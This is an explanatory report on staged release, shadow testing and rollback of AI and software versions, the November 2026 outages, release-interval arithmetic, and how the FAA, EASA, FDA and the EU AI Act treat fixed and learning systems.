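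A fault that affects one request in 1,000 has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 3,000 requests, according to the 3/n rule. If a service receives 100,000 requests a day and sends 1% of them to the new version, that version handles 3,000 requests in three days. The fault would affect about three requests in that time, compared with about 100 on the first day of a full release.

For an insurer with 100,000 claims a *year*, a 1% stage would need three years to reach 3,000 claims, and even a 10% stage would need more than three months. Shadow traffic works much better here, because the new version can process every claim without affecting a patient. It reaches 3,000 claims in 11 days, and people need to review only the claims on which the two versions disagree.

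In the example, the disagreements include several NIDDM patients whom version 1.5 rightly approves. They also include a patient whom it would approve by mistake, because the chart says "FH: NIDDM" (FH means family history) and it is the patient's mother who has diabetes. The insurer rejects version 1.5, and the build agent starts on version 1.6.

Shadow traffic won't reveal a mistake that both versions make. It also can't show how doctors would respond to the new decisions, so the insurer may still want a canary stage afterwards.

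#### Faults that appear without anyone noticing

The three-day figure assumes that somebody recognises the fault the first time it happens. If people notice only one case in five, detecting it takes 3/(0.001 × 0.2) = 15,000 requests, or 15 days. A wrongly approved patient is unlikely to complain, so the insurer can't rely on complaints to find wrongful approvals.

Detection is harder still if the old version makes similar mistakes. Suppose the old version gets 1% of requests wrong and the new one gets 1.1% wrong. The new version again harms one extra request in 1,000, but no single error looks unusual. A standard statistical test needs about 86,000 canary requests to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which takes almost three months at 1,000 requests a day.

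Checking the results every day makes a false alarm more likely. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm when applied once has about a 19% chance when applied ten times as the data accumulates. Lonkar recommends either a statistical method designed for repeated checks or fixed limits, such as stopping after two confirmed wrong refusals. The candidate also has to stay frozen during the canary, as in any other trial.

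The new version should be compared with the old one over the same days. If doctors' notes got longer last week, the new version may score worse than the old one did last month, even if it is better. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (2026) points out that an update made in response to drift is especially hard to judge, because conditions keep changing during the trial and the same drift may have corrupted the new version.

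If the trial meets the criteria, the insurer accepts the new version and uses it for all claims. If not, the insurer goes back to the old version.

### Going back to the old version

Rollback is fastest when the old version is already in place. Many devices have two slots for software. The new version is installed in the free slot while the old one keeps running, and the device then restarts from the new slot. If the new version doesn't confirm within a few minutes that it works, the start-up software switches back to the old one. This helps most when an update crashes the machine before it can receive a correction, as happened to many of the computers in the CrowdStrike outage. On servers, the insurer can get the same effect by leaving the old servers running and sending claims back to them.

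The stored version has to be complete. Lonkar's recovery package includes the old settings, the versions of the connected tools, and the steps for restoring stored data. The insurer should practise the whole procedure before a rollback is needed. A rented language model can be missing from the package, because a supplier that has withdrawn the old model may not bring it back.

With both versions available, an operator can use the new one for most requests and the old one where the new one seems likely to fail. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three updates for which it compares warning signs showed a clear gain, of 1.8 points. The old model also gets some answers wrong that the new one had right, and the best warning sign differed between updates.

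#### Data that the old version can't read

Version 1.4 stores a 1 if cheaper treatments have failed and a 0 if not. Suppose version 1.6 instead stores the number of treatments the patient has tried, and converts all the old records. After a rollback, a patient whose first treatment is working well still has a 1 on record, which version 1.4 reads as a failed treatment. If the patient's body mass index is at least 30, the program approves the claim. The rollback restored the exact code that the insurer tested, but left the records in the new format.

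Restoring a backup of the old records would fix this but lose every claim recorded since the conversion. It would be better for version 1.6 to write the new number in a new field and keep the old field up to date. The insurer can delete the old field one release later, when it no longer expects to roll back.

#### Actions that nobody can undo

A rollback can't recall what the program has already sent. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore defines rollback for agents as returning to a saved state and also carrying out a compensating action for each outside effect, where one exists. The insurer would have to find every claim that version 1.6 decided, decide it again with version 1.4, and write to the patients whose answer changes. These steps can't make up for the three weeks a patient may have gone without the drug. Starting with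 a 1% stage limits how many patients this can happen to.

Restoring an agent mid-task can also cause new errors. *Safe to Resume* (2026) found that an agent's restored state can disagree with the outside world or lack a record of what the agent has already done. For example, an agent that paid a bill after its state was last saved might pay it again. This can happen even if nobody has tampered with the saved state.

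#### Lessons left in memory

After a rollback from version 1.6 to version 1.4, the older version may read notes that 1.6 saved and repeat the mistake that prompted the rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, found rollback of any kind in only 27 of them. Most designs that let a user delete a memory leave copies of it in summaries written earlier.

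The survey considers the objection that overwriting a bad note is enough because most of what agents store is disposable. That is reasonable for a stale travel plan, but not for a note that affects who gets a drug. The insurer can prepare by labelling every note with the version that wrote it and the notes it came from. After a rollback, the program can ignore everything that came from version 1.6, including the summaries.

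#### Old flaws and malicious downgrades

Rolling back also restores every security flaw that the new version had fixed. An attacker can exploit this by installing an old version with a known flaw. The signature doesn't prevent this, because the insurer signed the old version too.

The usual defence is a counter that can only go up, stored where an intruder can't reset it. Each release has a number, and the computer won't run any release numbered below the counter. Raising the counter as soon as version 1.6 arrives would also block a legitimate rollback to 1.4, so the insurer should raise it only after accepting 1.6, and keep the canary period short if 1.4 has a serious flaw.

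If version 1.6 later turns out to be faulty, the insurer can add the security fix to the code of version 1.4 and release the result as version 1.7. This takes longer than switching back because the combination is new and needs its own checks.

### Emergency patches and the outages of November 2026

The insurer can't always wait 11 days. In October 2026, researchers disclosed critical flaws that AI had helped to find in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The rush to update continued into a second day, and some sites shut down temporarily, according to Claims Journal's *Critical PHP Flaws Spur Global Patch Effort, Temporary Shutdowns* (2026).

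The following month brought a series of large outages. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, describe these among others:

| Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Email and other workplace services | A hidden defect in an earlier update |
| Federal Aviation Administration | Its network, which stopped flights nationwide for over four hours | A malfunction |
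| JPMorgan Chase | Payments, which were late | A software bug |
| Apple | Its music, app and support services | An internal update |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified messages | Urgent security patches, according to the director of national intelligence |

Several of these involved updates, but US officials attributed only the NSA's outage to urgent patching. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that after the PHP patches some systems did "not come back up" as expected. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the disruption lasted three days and that some facilities were still opening late afterwards. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites multiple sources who also attributed the outage to urgent patching. The NSA itself spoke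 of "scheduled routine maintenance", which may be compatible, since an organisation can install an urgent patch during planned maintenance. It hasn't said how it tested the patches, so outsiders can't tell whether a short trial on a few machines would have prevented the outage.

Former security officials concluded that pressure to fix flaws quickly can raise the risk of downtime (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*). Delaying a patch is also risky. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that attackers use AI to work backwards from a published patch to the flaw it fixes.

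A rough calculation can help with the choice. Suppose each day without the patch carries a 1% chance of a break-in that would cost $5 million, an expected loss of $50,000 a day. An untested patch has a 10% chance of causing an outage that would cost $300,000, an expected loss of $30,000. If testing takes a day, the insurer should install the patch at once. If two hours of testing would catch most of the problems, it should test first, because two hours of waiting costs only about $4,000. (All these figures are invented.)

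An insurer should decide in advance which checks it can postpone. Checking the signature, running the saved test cases and running any automatic proofs take only minutes or hours, so the insurer can still do these before releasing a patch. The patch should change only the flawed part, go to a few machines first, and get the full set of checks afterwards. The insurer can also stop the program for a day and have people decide the claims. This delays some patients, but it avoids running either a program with a known security flaw or an untested patch.

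#### A slow release that failed anyway

Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, traces Microsoft's outage to an update for the servers that direct network traffic. The update was not rushed, since it passed its load tests and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. But the tests had focused on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the defect was worse on newer machines with more.

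According to Microsoft (2026), on November 12 maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams service had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. The servers could normally have handled this, but because of the defect they stopped responding one after another as each failure pushed more traffic onto the rest. Within two hours, more than 80% were down.

A canary would have revealed the defect only under the same load on the same machines, and three more months of ordinary use didn't reveal it either. Rollback didn't help much because Microsoft's usual tools couldn't quickly reverse a change that was months old. Engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier behaviour, and the disruption lasted almost 24 hours, according to the timeline in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Keeping the previous version ready is most useful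 for faults that appear within days. For older faults, the insurer needs a tested way to turn off a single change without removing later ones.

### How often to release

Checking each release costs money, but the core becomes more out of date every week without a release. A simple formula with invented figures illustrates how to balance the two.

Let V be the cost of checking one release and T the number of weeks between releases. Suppose a new version costs nothing in staleness on its first day, and that this cost then rises steadily at a rate d. With d = $1,000 per week per week, a core that is three weeks old loses $3,000 a week through outdated decisions. Over a whole interval, the staleness adds up to the area of a triangle with base T and height dT, which is dT²/2. Adding V and dividing by T gives the average cost per week:

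C(T) = V/T + dT/2

Short intervals make the first term large, and long intervals the second. The cost is lowest where the slope is zero:

−V/T² + d/2 = 0, so T = √(2V/d)

If checking a release costs $50,000, the best interval is √100 = 10 weeks, and the average cost is $10,000 a week. If checking costs $2,000, the best interval is √4 = 2 weeks, and the average cost is $2,000 a week.

Falling proof costs make cheaper checking plausible for ordinary code, but the insurer saves the most only if it also releases more often. If it kept the ten-week interval after its checking cost fell to $2,000, it would still pay $5,200 a week, almost all of it for staleness. Getting the interval exactly right matters less. With a checking cost of $50,000, releasing every 5 weeks or every 20 costs $12,500 a week, only a quarter more than the minimum.

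The formula leaves out the chance that a release causes an outage. If one release in 50 causes a $100,000 outage, the expected loss is $2,000 per release. Adding this to a checking cost of $2,000 raises the best interval from 2 weeks to √8, or about 2.8 weeks. Staleness can also jump overnight instead of growing steadily, as when somebody publishes a security flaw that needs an emergency patch whatever the schedule.

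Time can limit updates more than money does. The insurer needs 11 days of shadow traffic to collect 3,000 claims, so a two-week update schedule leaves three days to develop, test and approve the next version, unless work on one version overlaps with the trial of another.

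## How do regulators treat fixed and adaptive systems?

The insurer can start using a new version as soon as its own release owner signs it. A company that makes aircraft equipment or medical devices often needs a regulator's agreement too, and the changes that need new approval vary by industry. Aviation regulators expect a company to show that every new version of a fixed system is safe, and they have no settled way to approve a system that learns in flight. The US medical device regulator can approve a set of future changes in advance. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for systems it classes as high-risk.

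### Aircraft: new evidence for every version

The roadmap the FAA signed in July 2024 treats learned AI, which is fixed in operation, much like other aircraft equipment. A company assures its safety during design by gathering enough evidence to show that the risks are acceptable. If the aircraft already has a standard airworthiness certificate, adding AI means certifying the aircraft again. Every retrained version must also go through safety assurance.

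The FAA accepts that the time assurance takes limits how often a company can update its system. If assurance takes three months, retraining every month achieves little. The agency therefore wants ways to check revisions in proportion to the risk, but its roadmap doesn't contain any yet.

A fixed system can also need attention when only its surroundings change. The designer has to consider the full range of conditions it will meet during its life. Suppose a network recognises runways by their lights, and airports start installing a new kind of light. The FAA would handle this through its programme for aircraft already in service, as it would for any other equipment that no longer suits its environment.

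Learning AI, which keeps changing in operation, doesn't fit this process because nobody can qualify each version. The FAA says assurance would have to cover the learning itself. A company could build safety measures into the operating environment, or check safety at each step of learning, as Gordon's rovers do when they verify every change of plan. The agency thinks such systems may need new regulations, such as requirements for active monitoring or repeated certification.

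In 2024 the FAA called this a research topic and a lower priority, and expected it to stay at the earliest stage of readiness for more than three years. It thought regulators might agree on methods for highly critical *learned* systems in three to five years. The FAA planned to revise the roadmap periodically, but no second version seems to have appeared, so its dates are best read as estimates from 2024.

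#### Why a frozen network is still hard to approve

Engineers can normally trace each part of an aircraft's software to a requirement of the whole aircraft, which explains why the part is there. A neural network may have thousands of weights, and no engineer can say which requirement a particular weight serves. Freezing the weights gives the regulator a fixed version of the network to examine, but doesn't make the weights traceable to requirements.

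The FAA is starting with uses of AI where a failure would do little harm. Aviation engineers give each function a design assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Companies can gain experience with AI in less critical functions, small drones and experimental aircraft before anyone relies on it to fly passengers.

Runtime assurance, which pairs an adaptive system with a fixed monitor and backup controller, might eventually let the adaptive part change without a new approval each time. The FAA lists it as a research topic and asks why the backup isn't the main system if it can guarantee safe performance. One answer is that a backup may be safe only because it does so little. The FAA also asks how much confidence anyone can have in the backup's guarantee, which is harder to answer.

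#### Europe's proposed rules

The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, also limited its guidance to models that are "frozen" at the time of approval in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The guidance excludes models that learn online, meaning during operation. For supervised learning, in which people give the model the right answers during training, EASA said it would at first accept nothing more critical than level C. For unsupervised learning, which has no such answers, the limit was level D.

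EASA has started to turn the approach in its concept paper, which isn't law, into rules. In November 2025 it published detailed specifications for comment, NPA 2025-07. EASA explained in a trade publication, Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, that for now systems may not learn during operation in certified environments. Companies are to train their models offline, introduce updates through a controlled, documented process, and monitor the system in service for any decline.

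These specifications were still a proposal in September 2026. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period closed in March and EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and took comments until August 12. According to its announcement (EASA, 2026), the new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems built on explicit rules and logic), and advanced automation in which a person may supervise remotely or be absent. Including reinforcement learning doesn't imply allowing systems to learn in flight, because a developer can train a model by trial and error in a simulator and freeze it before approval. The announcement doesn't mention learning in operation, so it gives no reason to think EASA has relaxed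 its position on it.

#### A standard that excludes adaptive models

Regulators often rely on industry standards for the details. For machine learning, the main one will be ED-324, also called ARP6983, which a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is writing. According to the committee's slides for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue will cover only non-adaptive models trained offline by supervised learning, and only for functions no more critical than level C. The committee says it excluded online learning to limit risk.

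The slides describe a deployed model as ordinary software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. A model that changes every night would need to be qualified again after each change.

The limit for aircraft matches the one in EASA's 2024 paper. For air traffic management, which has its own criticality scale, the draft standard would cover software one level more critical than EASA said it would accept. A company could therefore follow the standard and still not get EASA's approval for its system.

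The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, and the committee now aims for December 31, 2026. A study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

#### The agent that writes the code

A company may also want to replace its build agent, perhaps with a newer model that writes better code. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that an AI tool may not need its own qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. A company that relies on the output without such a check should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

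This favours proofs that a separate checker verifies, because the company could then change agents freely and focus its evidence on the checker and the finished code. The FAA likewise holds companies responsible for their products and for showing compliance, no matter how they produced the documents.

### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

In the US, the maker of an FDA-cleared device generally needs a new submission for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in its intended use. Retraining a diagnostic model could easily be such a change. If every retraining needed a submission, a company might leave a known weakness in place because the paperwork cost more than the improvement was worth.

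The agency's remedy is the predetermined change control plan, which the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains for devices with AI. The company submits the plan together with the device, and it has three parts:

- A description of the planned changes.
- The method for developing, testing and introducing them.
- An assessment of their impact, including the risks they bring.

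If the FDA authorises the device with its plan, the company can make the changes described in the plan without another submission. Both low-risk and high-risk devices are eligible because the option covers all three main routes to the US market.

#### A change inside the plan and one outside it

A hypothetical program looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The FDA has cleared it for adults and for X-ray machines from two manufacturers. The company expects hospitals to buy machines from a third manufacturer, whose images look slightly different, so its plan describes retraining the model to read those images as well.

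The method in the plan requires the company to collect 300 fresh images of collapsed lungs from the new machine, with radiologists' diagnoses. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share that the program finds must be at least 90%. The company must also check that the program raises few false alarms on healthy lungs. It must then repeat both tests on images from the old machines, because the impact assessment identifies a risk that learning the new images will make the program worse at reading the old ones.

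Suppose the retrained program finds 282 of the 300 collapsed lungs, or 94%. The lower end of the interval is

0.94 − 1.96 · √(0.94 · 0.06 / 300) ≈ 0.913

This is above 90%, so if the other tests also succeed, the company can release the new version without asking the FDA again. If the program had found 276, or 92%, the same formula would give 88.9%. The company couldn't release that version under the plan, even though the FDA authorised this kind of change and the measured share is above 90%.

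Suppose the company discovers that the program also works well on children. The plan covers only adults, so the company has to make a new submission before it offers the program for children. Changing the authorised plan to include children would generally need the FDA's review too.

#### Updates that the software makes itself

Under the FDA's guidance, a plan can include changes that the software makes automatically and changes that differ from one hospital to another, as long as the company says so in the description. In principle, each hospital's copy of the X-ray program could adapt to that hospital's own machines.

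The company still has to describe each kind of change precisely enough to test it using the plan's method. "The program will keep learning from new images" would be too vague, because the FDA couldn't judge how the program might change. A more suitable plan might let the program adjust only its alarm threshold, within a stated range, after an automatic test on recent cases with confirmed diagnoses.

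The need for those confirmed diagnoses limits how often the system can be updated. If every update needs 300 fresh images of collapsed lungs, weekly updates need 15,600 a year. A single hospital would never see that many cases, so its program would have to update rarely or reuse old test images, which become less informative with each reuse.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how much companies use this freedom. Companies can make changes under an authorised plan without a new submission, so the number of authorised plans doesn't show how many updates they have made.

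### The EU AI Act: planned and unplanned changes

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies its strictest product rules to high-risk systems. These include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, and AI for listed sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Before selling such a system, the provider has to complete a *conformity assessment*, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight.

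Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines the term, and the definition has the structure of a small logical formula:

substantial = u ∧ (c ∨ p)

Here u means that the provider didn't foresee or plan the change in the first assessment, c means that the change affects whether the system meets the requirements, and p means that it alters the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed. An unplanned correction to a button's colour needs no new assessment, because u is true but c and p are false. An unplanned retraining that lowers accuracy below the required level does need a new assessment, because u and c are both true.

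The Act allows high-risk systems that continue to learn. Under Article 43(4), a change to such a system isn't a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the provider will keep the system compliant. The FDA's approach is similar, but under the Act, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves for most of the listed uses, so a system may go on sale without any outside body having reviewed its planned changes.

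Article 15(4) also requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of *feedback loops*, in which biased outputs influence the data that the system learns from later. The insurer's fraud list could create one. Suppose two clinics each send 1,000 claims, and 2% of the claims from each are fraudulent. If the list leads the insurer to investigate half of the first clinic's claims but only a tenth of the second's, the insurer will find about ten frauds at the first clinic and two at the second. A list that learns from these totals will rate the first clinic's fraud risk five times as high and send even more of its claims for investigation.

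Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company that substantially modifies somebody else's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties if the system remains high-risk. A hospital that buys a frozen model and retrains it on its own patients should therefore check whether the supplier planned for that change.

#### Where the insurer and the aircraft maker stand

The insurer's own program may fall outside the high-risk rules. The list of sensitive uses includes risk assessment and pricing for health insurance, and decisions by public authorities about access to essential benefits and services, including health care. A private insurer that uses AI only to decide claims doesn't clearly fit either description. The rules are much more likely to apply to a public health insurer.

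For aircraft, the AI Act mostly works through aviation law instead of applying directly. Article 108 requires the EU to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems (Chapter III, Section 2) into account when it makes aviation rules on AI safety components. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to those requirements. The rule on substantial modification is in a different section, so an aircraft maker has to check EASA's rules to see whether an update needs approval.

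#### What applies in December 2026

The Act takes effect in stages. Its prohibitions, such as the ban on social scoring, have applied since February 2025, and its obligations for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, providers have also had to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious.

The main high-risk rules were due to take effect on August 2, 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for products. Under that timetable, providers do not yet have to repeat a conformity assessment after a substantial modification.

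The transition also gives some companies a reason to freeze their systems. Under Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) A provider could sell a mediocre system before the starting date and then avoid improving it, because a significant improvement would bring it under the new rules, even if it made the system safer.

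### Which changes need a fresh approval

The table compares the approaches for four kinds of change. The European column describes the high-risk rules that are still to take effect.

| Change | Aircraft | Medical device in the US | High-risk system under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model, not planned in advance | Safety assurance for the new version | New submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | New assessment if it affects compliance |
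| Retrained model, planned in advance | Safety assurance for the new version | No new submission if the company follows its authorised plan | No new assessment if the provider documented the change at the start |
| New purpose | New evidence for the new function | New submission for a major change | New assessment |
| Learning during use | Research topic for the FAA; not permitted under EASA's proposal | Possible if an authorised plan covers it | Possible within changes determined in advance |

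Only EASA's proposal bans a kind of change outright. It bars systems from learning in certified operation, though a company may still retrain its model offline. The other rules set out what a company must do before a change reaches users. A company that freezes its core and releases checked versions already produces much of the evidence these regulators want, but a company whose system learns in use has to predict what the system will learn, or at least set testable limits.

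### Known faults that wait for approval

Critics of approval rules point out that a company may know how to fix a fault but have to keep the faulty version in use while regulators review the fix. The FDA aims to decide on the most common kind of device submission within 90 days, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions. If the X-ray program misses two collapsed lungs a week that an improved version would find, it will miss 26 of them during a 13-week review.

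According to FDA guidance from 2017, a change that only strengthens cybersecurity, or only restores a device to its FDA-cleared specification, usually needs no new submission. A change control plan can cover improvements that the company anticipates. If an unforeseen fault appears, the company can immediately warn hospitals and advise them to stop using the program on the affected machines while the FDA reviews the fix.

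Regulators can also act quickly when a fault is dangerous. In November 2025, Airbus found that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight-control data in some of its A320 aircraft, and EASA issued an emergency directive. The problem potentially affected about 6,000 aircraft, and airlines dealt with most of them within days, in many cases by reinstalling the previous software version. That version had already been approved, so nobody had to approve new code in a hurry. This was conventional software, but returning to an approved version would have the same advantage for a learned model.

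The objection still holds for an unforeseen improvement that is valuable but does not address an emergency, because patients lose something while they wait for it. Review also protects them from improvements that turn out to be mistakes, and a bad update to an X-ray program reaches every hospital that installs it. Whether this protection outweighs the loss depends on how often companies' own tests miss serious faults. That is a reason to make reviews faster for companies with good records rather than to abolish them.

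### Companies that test their own updates

The opposite worry is that advance plans give companies too much freedom. The FDA examines a plan once, and afterwards the company runs the tests and judges the results. It may also try many candidates. Suppose an unacceptable version has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the company tests 20 such versions independently, the chance that at least one passes is

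1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The company could then release that version and truthfully report that it met the criterion. Small losses within the permitted margin could also add up over successive updates.

A well-written plan can prevent both problems. It can limit the number of attempts or require fresh test cases for each one, and it can require the company to compare every update with the version the FDA originally reviewed, as Lonkar proposes for agents. The FDA can refuse a plan without such protections and can later inspect the company's records. Because a plan covers particular changes, permission to support a new X-ray machine doesn't include permission to diagnose a new disease.

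This is a good defence of narrow plans like the one for the X-ray program, where the change can be described in a sentence and radiologists can supply the right answers. It is weaker for a plan that covers many kinds of change, because the reviewer has to imagine how those changes might interact. It is weakest for the AI Act's listed uses, where a provider may write the plan, assess it and test the updates without outside review. A provider could reduce that weakness voluntarily by having an independent evaluator keep the test cases.
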